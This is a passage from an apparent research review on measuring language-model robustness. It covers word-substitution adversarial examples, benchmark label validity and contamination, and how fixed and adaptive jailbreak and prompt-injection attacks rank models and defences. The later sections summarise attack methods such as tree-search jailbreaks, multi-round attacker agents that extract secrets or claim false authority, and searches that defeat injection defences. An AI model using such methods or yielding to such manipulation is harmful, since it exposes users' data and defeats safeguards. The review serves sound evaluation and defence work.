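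Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2, which was harder to fool, to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen to Llama. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar pattern within the BERT family, where models trained on more text resisted examples made against models trained on less. A test set built by attacking BERT therefore relies on the weaker direction of transfer when it is used on newer models. The pattern isn't reliable, though, since the most heavily trained surrogate model used to build AdvGLUE++ produced the examples that GPT-4 handled best.

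### Better aim with old surrogates

Low transfer can also result from the search method. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a method for finding examples that transfer without any feedback from the target. To attack a chat model, they used four old classifiers as surrogates (ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional one). The program runs several searches, weighting the surrogates differently each time so that no single one dominates. Each search replaces more words than the 15% limit allows, then undoes the least useful replacements until the text is back within the limit. Finally, the program prioritizes versions that still fool the surrogates after a few more synonym swaps, since an example that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer.

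The table compares its success rates with those of two earlier methods that also combine several surrogates. Each method could try ten altered versions of a text, and the attack counted as a success if at least one of them worked.

| Target | News topics, earlier methods | News topics, SEP-Attack | Yelp reviews, earlier methods | Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3%, 18.8% | 38.7% | 9.1%, 12.2% | 65.0% |
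| Mistral 7B | 16.5%, 20.4% | 41.6% | 16.8%, 22.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8%, 15.6% | 32.3% | 16.3%, 14.5% | 64.4% |

Testing Llama with only the weakest of these methods would have understated how easily it can be fooled. That method made it fail 9% of the time on Yelp reviews, while SEP-Attack's better search raised this to 65% without attacking any chat model. SEP-Attack also succeeded against BERT on 58.8% of news stories and 70.2% of film-review sentences. Replacing its varied weights with random ones lowered the success rate on news stories only to 57.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from other parts of the search.

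The paper also reports that SEP-Attack beat attacks that query the target directly, but those attacks were limited to 100 queries per text. Under that limit, TextFooler fooled BERT on 7.1% of IMDB reviews. It was far more successful in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where it used more than ten times as many queries per review.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap between attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B that were adapted to the target model and those that were not. An earlier method, which tells a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without guidance about the target's weaknesses, succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Sultana and colleagues instead let the attacking model see whether each attempt had worked and revise it up to eight times. Their two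 versions of this search succeeded between 25% and 100% of the time.

Some of those successes may not be real errors. Sultana and colleagues found that the search often made hateful comments milder and removed links and phone numbers from spam. A classifier that no longer flags such a message may be right. The same problem affects their finding that examples made against GPT-4o fooled other classifiers 68–100% of the time, since a message that is no longer hateful would be counted as fooling every accurate classifier. The near-zero success rate for unguided edits still isn't evidence of robustness, but the true success rate of a well-aimed attack could be well below the reported rate.

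### Test items in the training data

A model might also do well on old examples because it saw them in training. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on whether test items had leaked into training data. Contributors found items from GLUE, the source of AdvGLUE's sentences, in the web collections C4, OSCAR and RedPajama and in the Pile, a mixed collection. They also reported contamination with GLUE items for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with ANLI items for GPT-3, GLaM and models trained on FLAN data.

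AdvGLUE isn't among the contaminated sets in these tables, but that is only weak evidence that models haven't trained on it. The database covers only what volunteers chose to check, and the companies behind most leading models don't publish their training data. Being listed doesn't prove much either, since any overlap above zero is enough to put a set on the list.

If a model's training data includes test inputs, it matters whether the answers are there too, because the model could then recall them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, makes this distinction and places GLUE's test inputs among those that appear without answers. For ANLI, *GLaM* (2021) reports that 962 of 1,000 first-round validation items shared some string of words with the training data, as did 968 of 1,000 in the second round and 596 of 1,200 in the third. The passages in the first two rounds came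 from Wikipedia, so the training data may contain only those passages and not the workers' hypotheses or the answers.

AdvGLUE consists of altered sentences from GLUE's labelled development data. A model that had memorised an original sentence and its label might recognise the altered version and answer correctly without being any more robust to changed words in general.

Newer models don't seem to have memorised AdvGLUE. In Deniz and colleagues' 2025 tests, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 got between 64% and 80% of its sentiment items right. These were almost certainly the public items, so models that had memorised the answers should have done much better. Partial exposure could still have raised these scores a little.

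### Telling the explanations apart

When a new model rarely fails on old examples, it may have become more robust, the examples may not target its weaknesses, or it may have seen them in training. Three tests on the same model would help separate these explanations. An evaluator would first run the published examples, then test new ones made by repeating the original attacks on the original surrogate models with unpublished source sentences. Finally, the evaluator would search directly for examples that fool the new model, with the same limits on changes to the text.

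| Explanation | Published old examples | Fresh examples from old surrogates | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | few failures | few failures | few failures |
| Poor aim | few failures | few failures | many failures |
| Exposure in training | few failures | more failures | depends on the model's robustness |

All three tests need the model's accuracy on the unaltered sentences and people to check the altered ones. Otherwise, the evaluator could repeat the problems in the GPT-3.5 and hate-speech results. The evaluator should also confirm that the direct search can fool a model with known weaknesses, such as BERT. More than one explanation can be true, since a model might be somewhat more robust than BERT and still owe part of its score to the fact that the old examples weren't designed to fool it.

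None of these studies ran all three tests on one model. For open models, researchers can check for exposure more easily by comparing scores on AdvGLUE's public items with scores on its hidden test set. A model that does clearly better on the public items, after allowing for any difference in difficulty, was probably trained on some of them.

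## Whether altered sentences keep their correct answers

A score on altered sentences is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the recorded answers are still correct after the sentences are altered. This condition applies to fixed sets, rebuilt sets and adaptive attacks, because all three score the model against the recorded answer.

Suppose a share $q$ of the altered items have a wrong recorded answer, and a model reads altered items correctly with probability $a$. On a task with two labels, its measured score is

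$$s = a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

The second term covers items where the model answers incorrectly and happens to match the wrong label. A model that answers every item correctly scores $1-q$. If 30% of the labels are wrong, it scores 70%, although its robust accuracy is 100%.

Adaptive attacks can make this problem worse because a search may try hundreds of altered versions of each sentence, while a simple fixed set contains only one. The search succeeds if the model's answer to any version differs from the original label. Suppose that 1% of the versions that pass an attack's filters change the right answer, at random. A perfect reader would score 99% on the fixed set, but only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, against a search that tries 100 versions of each sentence. A weak model usually fails on a valid version first, which ends the search. The search runs longer against a more robust model, so correct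 answers marked as errors probably make up a growing share of an attack's successes as models improve.

A bigger query budget doesn't always make an attack change more words, though. *LBA* (2026) compares a new attack for small query budgets with older attacks on BERT. On MR film reviews, raising the budget from 50 to 150 queries increased TextFooler's success rate from 14% to 73%, and the average share of words it changed from 11% to 15%. LeapAttack starts with a heavily altered sentence that already fools the model, then uses its queries to work back towards the original. The same budget increase reduced its share of changed words from 24% to 15%.

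### How often people disagree with the recorded answer

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and an older attack preserved the meaning of the original text. On a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree", the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a film review's phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its classification of the review from positive to negative, as many human readers would.

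Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. This doesn't prove that most of the original successes were invalid, because stricter limits also exclude some valid changes, which leaves the attack fewer to try. Some of the surviving examples were convincing. One review told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and BERT classified it as positive after "film" was changed to "films".

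A change in meaning doesn't always change the correct answer, since a review that goes from "dull" to "slow" is still negative. Asking people to label the altered text is a more direct test. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that the majority vote of three workers matched the recorded answer on only 71.5% of the duplicate-question items that TextFooler had altered. Most of the problems came from bad synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

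*LBA* includes a similar check with ten volunteers and another with GPT-4o. The table shows how often their labels matched the recorded ones, with ranges covering five attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, unaltered | GPT-4o, altered | Volunteers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences) | 91.5% | 61–66% | 63–70% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 73–87% | not tested |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 93.3% | 61–92% | 64–91% |
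| Yelp (long reviews) | 98.4% | 92–95% | not tested |

Long reviews mostly kept their correct labels after being altered, probably because many different words reveal the writer's opinion. The low figures for IMDB come from a single attack, and the other four attacks scored at least 87% with both kinds of judge. On single sentences, volunteers disagreed with the recorded label about a third of the time. There is no figure for how often they disagreed on unaltered sentences, so some of that disagreement may be ordinary human error.

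### Where AdvGLUE's 90% comes from

Wang and colleagues filtered out around 90% of the examples their attacks generated for AdvGLUE, including those that did not fool every one of the three surrogate models. A sentence that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid. However, they state in the paper's abstract that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, so other researchers could easily conclude that 90% of adversarial examples are invalid.

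Their appendix separates the reasons for removal. These are averages over the five word-level attacks, as percentages of all the candidates:

| Task | Failed to transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed on another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
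| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Annotators saw only the examples that the automatic filters had left, and they rejected 53–71% of them. They agreed on a different label for 18–31% of the examples they saw, and for another 32–52%, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed on any label. The rejected examples made up only 10–14% of all candidates, but that figure underestimates the share that were invalid because annotators did not see the candidates that the filters had removed.

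Some of those items would have been rejected even if no attack had altered them. Wang and colleagues also had their qualified workers label 100 unaltered items per task, and the workers' vote was wrong on from 5% of them on SST-2 to 15% on MNLI.

The annotators' agreement with each other gives another measure of how unclear the sentences were. Wang and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

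$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Before filtering | After filtering | Unaltered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| QNLI | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
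| QQP | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Before filtering, annotators' agreement on QNLI was barely better than chance. Agreement rose afterward partly because the filter removed the items that people disagreed about. Even after filtering, annotators agreed less on the altered SST-2, QNLI and QQP items than on unaltered ones.

Whether altered sentences keep their correct answers also depends heavily on the type of attack. On film reviews, annotators rejected 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw, but 63% of TextFooler's. People can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but they may be unable to guess the original word from a bad synonym.

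Even careful checking misses some errors. One AdvGLUE item that Wang and colleagues print originally paired two questions, whether someone can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and whether they can at 24. The recorded answer was "not equivalent". An automatic rewrite changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions now ask about the same age. The surrogate models labeled them equivalent, which seems right.

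### A stricter success rate

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta and colleagues included label validity in the attack success rate. They ran five attacks on their 19 fine-tuned models, using 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE substitute words, DeepWordBug makes typos, and TextBugger does both.

They also added a detector, a BERT classifier trained to tell ordinary inputs from ones altered by TextFooler. Under their definition, an attack succeeds only if it fools the model, gets past the detector and leaves the correct answer unchanged:

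$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[d(x') = \text{real}]\;\mathbf{1}[y(x') = y]$$

$C$ is the set of inputs the model $f$ originally got right, $x'$ is the altered version of $x$, and $d$ is the detector. $y$ is the recorded answer, and $y(x')$ is the correct answer for the altered version. The usual success rate includes only the first of the three conditions.

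TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from 2019, fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug had the smallest drop on MNLI, at 51.5 percentage points.

Changes to the correct answer explain part of this. On MNLI, three of the five attacks changed the correct answer about 40% of the time on average, and BAE did so more often. On AG News the rates ranged from 11% to 32%, perhaps because a few bad synonyms usually don't change a news story's topic.

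The answers treated as correct for the altered texts came from GPT-4, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of them were wrong. One of the researchers checked 100 examples from each of two attacks, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, on each dataset. On MNLI, GPT-4's answers matched the researcher's on 80% of TextFooler's examples and 84% of DeepWordBug's. These figures exclude examples the researcher considered too garbled or ambiguous to label, which made up 35% of TextFooler's and 17% of DeepWordBug's.

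A rough correction for GPT-4's mistakes is possible. Let $t$ be the true share of changed labels and $e$ the labeller's error rate. MNLI has three labels, so suppose that when GPT-4 mislabels a changed example, it picks the original label half the time. The observed share is then

$$t\left(1-\tfrac{e}{2}\right) + (1-t)\,e$$

If the reported share is 40%, the true share is about 35% if GPT-4 is wrong 10% of the time, and 29% if it is wrong 20% of the time. Both estimates are still too high to ignore.

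But changed labels can't explain most of the fall to 6%. If TextFooler had changed the correct label in 40% of its attacks on GPT2-XL, and all of those had counted as successes, about 55% of attacks would still have fooled the model without changing the correct answer. The detector must have stopped nearly all of these, which isn't surprising, because Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's output.

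Supporters of adaptive attacks can fairly object that the 6% was measured against non-adaptive attacks. All five attacks searched for texts that fooled the classifier, without trying to get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner's digit detector also looked excellent until they included it in the search. An attacker who knew about the detector could reject flagged versions during the search, but the study did not measure how often that would work. The correction for changed labels applies to both kinds of attack, because an invalid example is still invalid when an adaptive search finds it.

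### GPT-4 and the duplicate questions

Label errors may also explain why GPT-4 scored only 23.14% on the AdvGLUE++ duplicate questions altered to fool Alpaca. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and if the attacks had only confused GPT-4, its score should have moved towards 50%.

For example, suppose the questions "How do I buy a car with bad credit?" and "Can I buy a car if my credit is poor?" are recorded as having the same meaning. An attack replaces "buy" with "lease" in the first question only. The two words are related and the sentence still reads well, but the questions no longer mean the same thing. A model that correctly answers "no" will be marked wrong, and one that answers "yes" will be marked right. Duplicate questions are especially vulnerable to this problem because they have to match in every important detail.

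Other results in *DecodingTrust* fit this explanation. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could both read the altered questions well and many labels were wrong, their error rates should be about equal. GPT-3.5 scored 24.62% on the same items, and the two models had similar error rates under each attack. SemAttack's examples, for instance, fooled GPT-4 89.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 88.9%. On sentiment items made with the same attack and surrogate, the rates were much further apart, at 38.8% and 63.9%. Wrong labels would also help explain why some much smaller models beat GPT-4 on the duplicate questions in the full set.

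But wrong labels would have to be extremely common to explain the whole result. GPT-4 got 91.87% of the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE right. If it read the altered questions equally well, the formula at the start of this section gives $q = 82\%$. The annotators in *AdvExpander* disagreed with only 28.5% of TextFooler's labels. At that rate, GPT-4 would score about 68%. AdvGLUE's annotators chose a different label for 31% of the duplicate-question examples they saw and couldn't agree on another 37%. Even at those rates, GPT-4 would score about 51% if it matched the recorded label on half of the unclear items.

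So either AdvGLUE++ has far more wrong labels than these earlier samples, or something else also lowered the score. More wrong labels are quite possible, since Wang and colleagues describe no human check of the new set. GPT-4 may also have made real errors on many of the questions. Even TextBugger, which adds typos that seldom change what a question means, had a 51% success rate.

The mix of labels may matter too. If Alpaca tended to answer "yes" to every pair, the attacks would have altered mostly true duplicates, and changing one word can easily turn a duplicate pair into two different questions. Counting the recorded answers in the public data would quickly test this.

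Human labels could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Several people would label each altered pair without seeing the recorded answer, along with some unaltered pairs to measure their ordinary error rate. An evaluator could then score GPT-4 only on the altered pairs where people confirmed the recorded answer. A score near 90% would mean that bad labels had caused most of the original failure, while a low score would show that the examples made against Alpaca had exposed a real weakness. Five labels for each of the 1,080 altered pairs would cost about $540 at AdvGLUE's rates of pay.

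### Checking validity in new attacks

Evaluators can't pay people to label every version that an adaptive search tries, but they can have people check the successful ones. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends reporting a second success rate that counts only the examples people judge to have kept their meaning. A large gap between the two rates shows that many of the attack's successes are invalid because the meaning changed.

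Checking only a sample takes less work, but the annotators need to be asked whether the correct answer still holds. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests systems that detect AI-written text, had three annotators check 300 rewritten passages. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.71, and at least 92% of the passages were still fluent and on topic. That check may be enough when the label is who wrote a text, but it would be too weak for duplicate questions, since the altered question about leasing a car is also fluent and on topic.

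Researchers can also put a validity check inside the search. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) describes attacks on models that grade generated text, such as replies in a conversation. The search uses a strong language model as a judge in place of people, and looks for texts that the judge and the target model grade differently. People agreed with the judge nearly as often as the two most similar annotators agreed with each other (77% of the time).

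That still leaves many disputed cases, and the search may favour them. It selects texts on which the judge and the target disagree, so a text that the judge gets wrong and the target gets right counts as a successful attack. The judge's error rate could therefore be much higher among successful attacks than in a random sample of text, which is why people need to check the successful attacks themselves. If the judge shares the target's weaknesses, both may give the same wrong answer to a valid example. The search then discards that example, and the target looks more robust than it is.

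## Whether fixed and adaptive tests rank models alike

A fixed test set can greatly overstate models' robust accuracy and still rank the models correctly. Whether it ranks them correctly depends partly on how its builders selected the examples.

### How selection affects the order

Suppose someone builds a fixed test set by altering 1,000 sentences and keeping the 100 whose altered versions fool three old models. A new model gets 80 of these right. Its 20 failures show only that its robust accuracy over the original 1,000 sentences is at most 98%. The set doesn't test the other 900 sentences, and an attack run directly on the new model might make it fail on most of them.

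The old models score zero because the builder discarded every example that any of them got right. The 80-point gap is therefore very weak evidence of how much more robust the new model is. A fourth old model, no better than the other three, would probably also score above zero, since nobody chose the examples to fool it.

Selection can also give different scores to new models that are equally robust. Suppose models A and B both have a robust accuracy of 70% on the 1,000 sentences, so a perfect attack could make each model fail on 300 of them. Model A resembles the old models, and 60 of the 100 stored examples fool it. Model B has different weaknesses, and only 20 fool it. Model A therefore scores 40% on the stored examples, and model B scores 80%.

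Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to all test sets that consist of one model's failures. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors or just different ones, because examples that would expose its own errors never enter the set. Developers might even gain by training on unusual data so that their model's mistakes don't overlap with the old model's. Bowman and Dahl suggest using ordinary benchmarks for routine testing and holding occasional competitions, which would be a form of adaptive testing, to compare how hard it is to find valid adversarial examples for each system.

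Their position paper contains no experiments, but Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already measured the effect in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with TextFooler and stored the results, including the sentences on which the attack failed. They then trained two more copies of BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed, and did the same with RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

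| Model | Stored examples | Fresh attack on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, the copy attacked | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| BERT, second copy | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| BERT, third copy | 45.8% | 3.0% |
| RoBERTa, the copy attacked | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| RoBERTa, second copy | 41.6% | 5.8% |
| RoBERTa, third copy | 40.9% | 9.3% |

The new copies of BERT looked about 40 points more robust than the original on the stored examples, but they did slightly worse than the original under fresh attacks. Stored examples put the surrogate, the model used to create them, at a disadvantage, which is one reason to be careful with BERT's low AdvGLUE score.

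Leaving out the surrogate removes the worst of the distortion, since the other two copies of each model score about the same on the stored examples, but those copies can still be ranked in the wrong order. Si and colleagues tested two new RoBERTa copies with the PWWS attack on 488 IMDB reviews. One scored 65.6% on stored examples and 27.5% when attacked directly. The other scored higher on stored examples, at 73.4%, but lower under direct attack, at 17.2%.

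### Filtering with 18 different models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of selecting examples without altering their text. They used AFLite, a procedure that removes examples that are easy for a given model. It trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples, discards the test items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on what remains. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on every filtered set.

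Stronger filtering models produced harder sets, but the order of the tested models changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Because the scores were so close together, a few items could move a model several places. The order was more stable on two multiple-choice datasets, where models still scored well above chance and those that did better before filtering tended to do better afterward.

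Models also did worse on sets filtered with their own pretrained version. Almost all of them fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Results on ANLI were similar. In its second and third rounds, workers had tried to fool RoBERTa. When Phang and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ordinary entailment data, it scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

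The original annotators had also agreed less on the labels of items that survived stronger filters. Models are then compared on the most disputed examples, some of which may have wrong labels. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which might make the ranking more stable but wouldn't fix the disputed labels. AdvGLUE's builders used three surrogate models and checked labels, but all three were BERT-type models and probably shared many weaknesses.

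### Three Anthropic models under templates and search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on much newer models. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

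The fixed attacks were six ready-made templates, each applied to every request. In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model wrote a new version of each request but got no feedback from the target. In tree search, the attacking model wrote several versions and used the target's responses to develop the most promising ones over up to three steps.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
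| Fixed templates, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion, per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, per request | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under both the templates and tree search. The templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, a difference too large to be due to chance. But this agreement is weak evidence that the two tests rank models alike, because two unrelated tests would order two models the same way half the time. Running the templates on Fable 5.1 would have made the comparison more informative. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor under both of the other attacks, and the templates might or might not have shown the same decline.

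The success rates also use different units. The template rate is the share of 46,956 attempts that succeeded, with six attempts per request, while the tree search rate counts each search once, however many prompts it sends. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates that aren't comparable. If every template success was on a different request, the template rate per request would be about 1.0% for Opus and 0.2% for Fable 5. Tree search would still have succeeded about 8 times as often on Opus and 23 times as often on Fable 5, but it also had more than six chances per request, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

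New text matters as well as feedback. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests against Fable 5.1, almost as often as tree search. About half of tree search's successes against each Fable model also came at the first step, when the search had little or no feedback. Supporters of regenerated test sets essentially propose storing newly written prompts like these and giving them unchanged to every model. But such a set would have greatly understated Fable 5's weakness to search, since one-shot persuasion succeeded on only 0.42% of requests against that model.

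### What else could change the order

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from how often it gave an empty response. Across persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Counting only non-empty responses, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. The gaps remain large under persuasion, which succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively.

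An empty reply does no harm, so the original rates are better for estimating how often an attacker gets a harmful answer. The adjusted rates are more useful for finding out whether a model is hard to manipulate once it engages with a request.

Another problem with the comparison to Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested that model some months later, with a newer attacking model and a different model guiding the tree search. A better attacker could have made Fable 5.1 look weaker. Franco argues that this would have raised all the success rates by similar amounts, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often as it had against Fable 5 and tree search only 1.7 times as often. That argument isn't conclusive, because a better attacker may help most when the attack gets only one attempt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. Franco used the same attacker for Opus 4.8 and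 Fable 5, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

The judging rule can also change the ranking. For persuasion and tree search combined, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate whether Franco required one judge or all five to call an answer harmful. But Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and better when Franco required three or more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six models scored with 12 versions of a judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped places.

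### One round against fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) kept the models and tasks the same and varied how long the attack could continue. They built 21 simulated tasks, such as reviewing a supplier or drafting replies to customers, in which an attacker tries to make the target produce a forbidden output. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. They ran every combination of task, attacker and target five times, for a total of 945 trials.

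Each trial lasted up to 15 rounds. The target started fresh in every round, but the attacker could see its own earlier attempts and the target's replies. Jain and colleagues calculated what the success rates would have been if the trials had ended sooner.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
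| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(These are the revised figures. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds.)

Gemini was the easiest to attack at every cutoff, but its first-round rate is based on three successful attacks in 315 trials. The first-round results did not distinguish Opus from GPT-5.4. Later rounds didn't clearly distinguish them either, since GPT-5.4 looked slightly more robust up to round 10 and slightly less robust by round 15. The final difference could easily be chance. Under a broader scoring rule that also counted forbidden text in places the main rule ignored, Opus had 48 failures and GPT-5.4 had 34.

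The first round isn't a fixed test, because the attacker wrote new text for each trial. It also allowed one attempt instead of 15, so the table doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on three tasks by giving two attackers the same limit of 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its history succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, and the attacker that couldn't see it had no successes. Feedback clearly helped, but an attacker with no memory may keep writing similar text, so a varied set of stored attacks might have done better.

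The same study includes a small test of stored attacks. Jain and colleagues saved the message sequences from 62 successful trials and replayed each one three times against all three models. The table shows how often the replays succeeded.

| Attacks originally found against | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
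| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

A fixed set built by attacking Opus would make Gemini look like the most robust of the three models, even though live attacks succeeded against Gemini about twice as often as against Opus. If each model faces only the attacks found against the other two, the success rates are 2.7% for Opus, 7.3% for GPT-5.4 and 40.3% for Gemini. These rates rank the models in the same order as 15 rounds of live attacks did, so leaving out a model's own attacks again helped. But the result is fragile, because 26 of the 29 successes against Gemini came from 12 sequences found against GPT-5.4.

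The overall order also hides large differences between tasks. In a repeat with 60 trials per model on each task, Opus revealed another user's secret in 30 trials, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When the attacker falsely claimed authority over a decision about a research paper, Gemini gave in 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. A test with more tasks of one kind could reverse the order of Opus and Gemini, whether its attacks were fixed or adaptive.

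### Comparing longer lists

Longer lists give a better idea of how closely two rankings match. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent built on Qwen3-4B with no defence and with eight defences, using five stored attacks and six adaptive ones in each case. The table shows the attacks' average success rates. He and colleagues designed RETA, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the other defences.

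| Defence | Stored attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between an entry's positions in the two lists, and there are $n$ entries, then

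$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and unrelated orders average 0. For this table, $\rho$ is about 0.47. Most of the disagreement comes from PIGuard, which drops from second place to last. Without it, $\rho$ rises to about 0.91. PIGuard is a detector trained to recognise injections, and it may have blocked the stored attacks because they resembled its training examples.

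The agreement also depends on how the results are combined. Robustness concerns the worst case, so it makes sense to compare each defence's worst result under stored attacks with its worst under adaptive attacks. This gives a correlation of about 0.83 across all nine entries. But when He and colleagues repeated the tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was only about 0.28 for the averages and 0.15 for the worst results.

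These correlations are rough. He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Each case therefore changes an adaptive result by 2.5 percentage points, and defences with similar scores could easily swap places. The table also compares defences for only one model. Rankings of different models might be more consistent across the two kinds of test if nobody has trained those models against the stored attacks.

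Model rankings seem more stable when the tests resemble each other. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked seven recent models using the same search method with four different attacking models. When the strongest attacker replaced the weakest, 18 of the 21 pairs of targets stayed in the same order, two swapped and one became a tie. The models in each swapped pair were within three percentage points of each other under the strongest attacker. However, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the three weaker attackers, so those tests couldn't have distinguished it from an even more robust model.

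*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found a stable division between stronger and weaker models. It used random and expert-guided search to look for jailbreaks that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Both methods found many against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a count of zero doesn't mean that a model resists every attack, as Franco's results for Fable 5 show.

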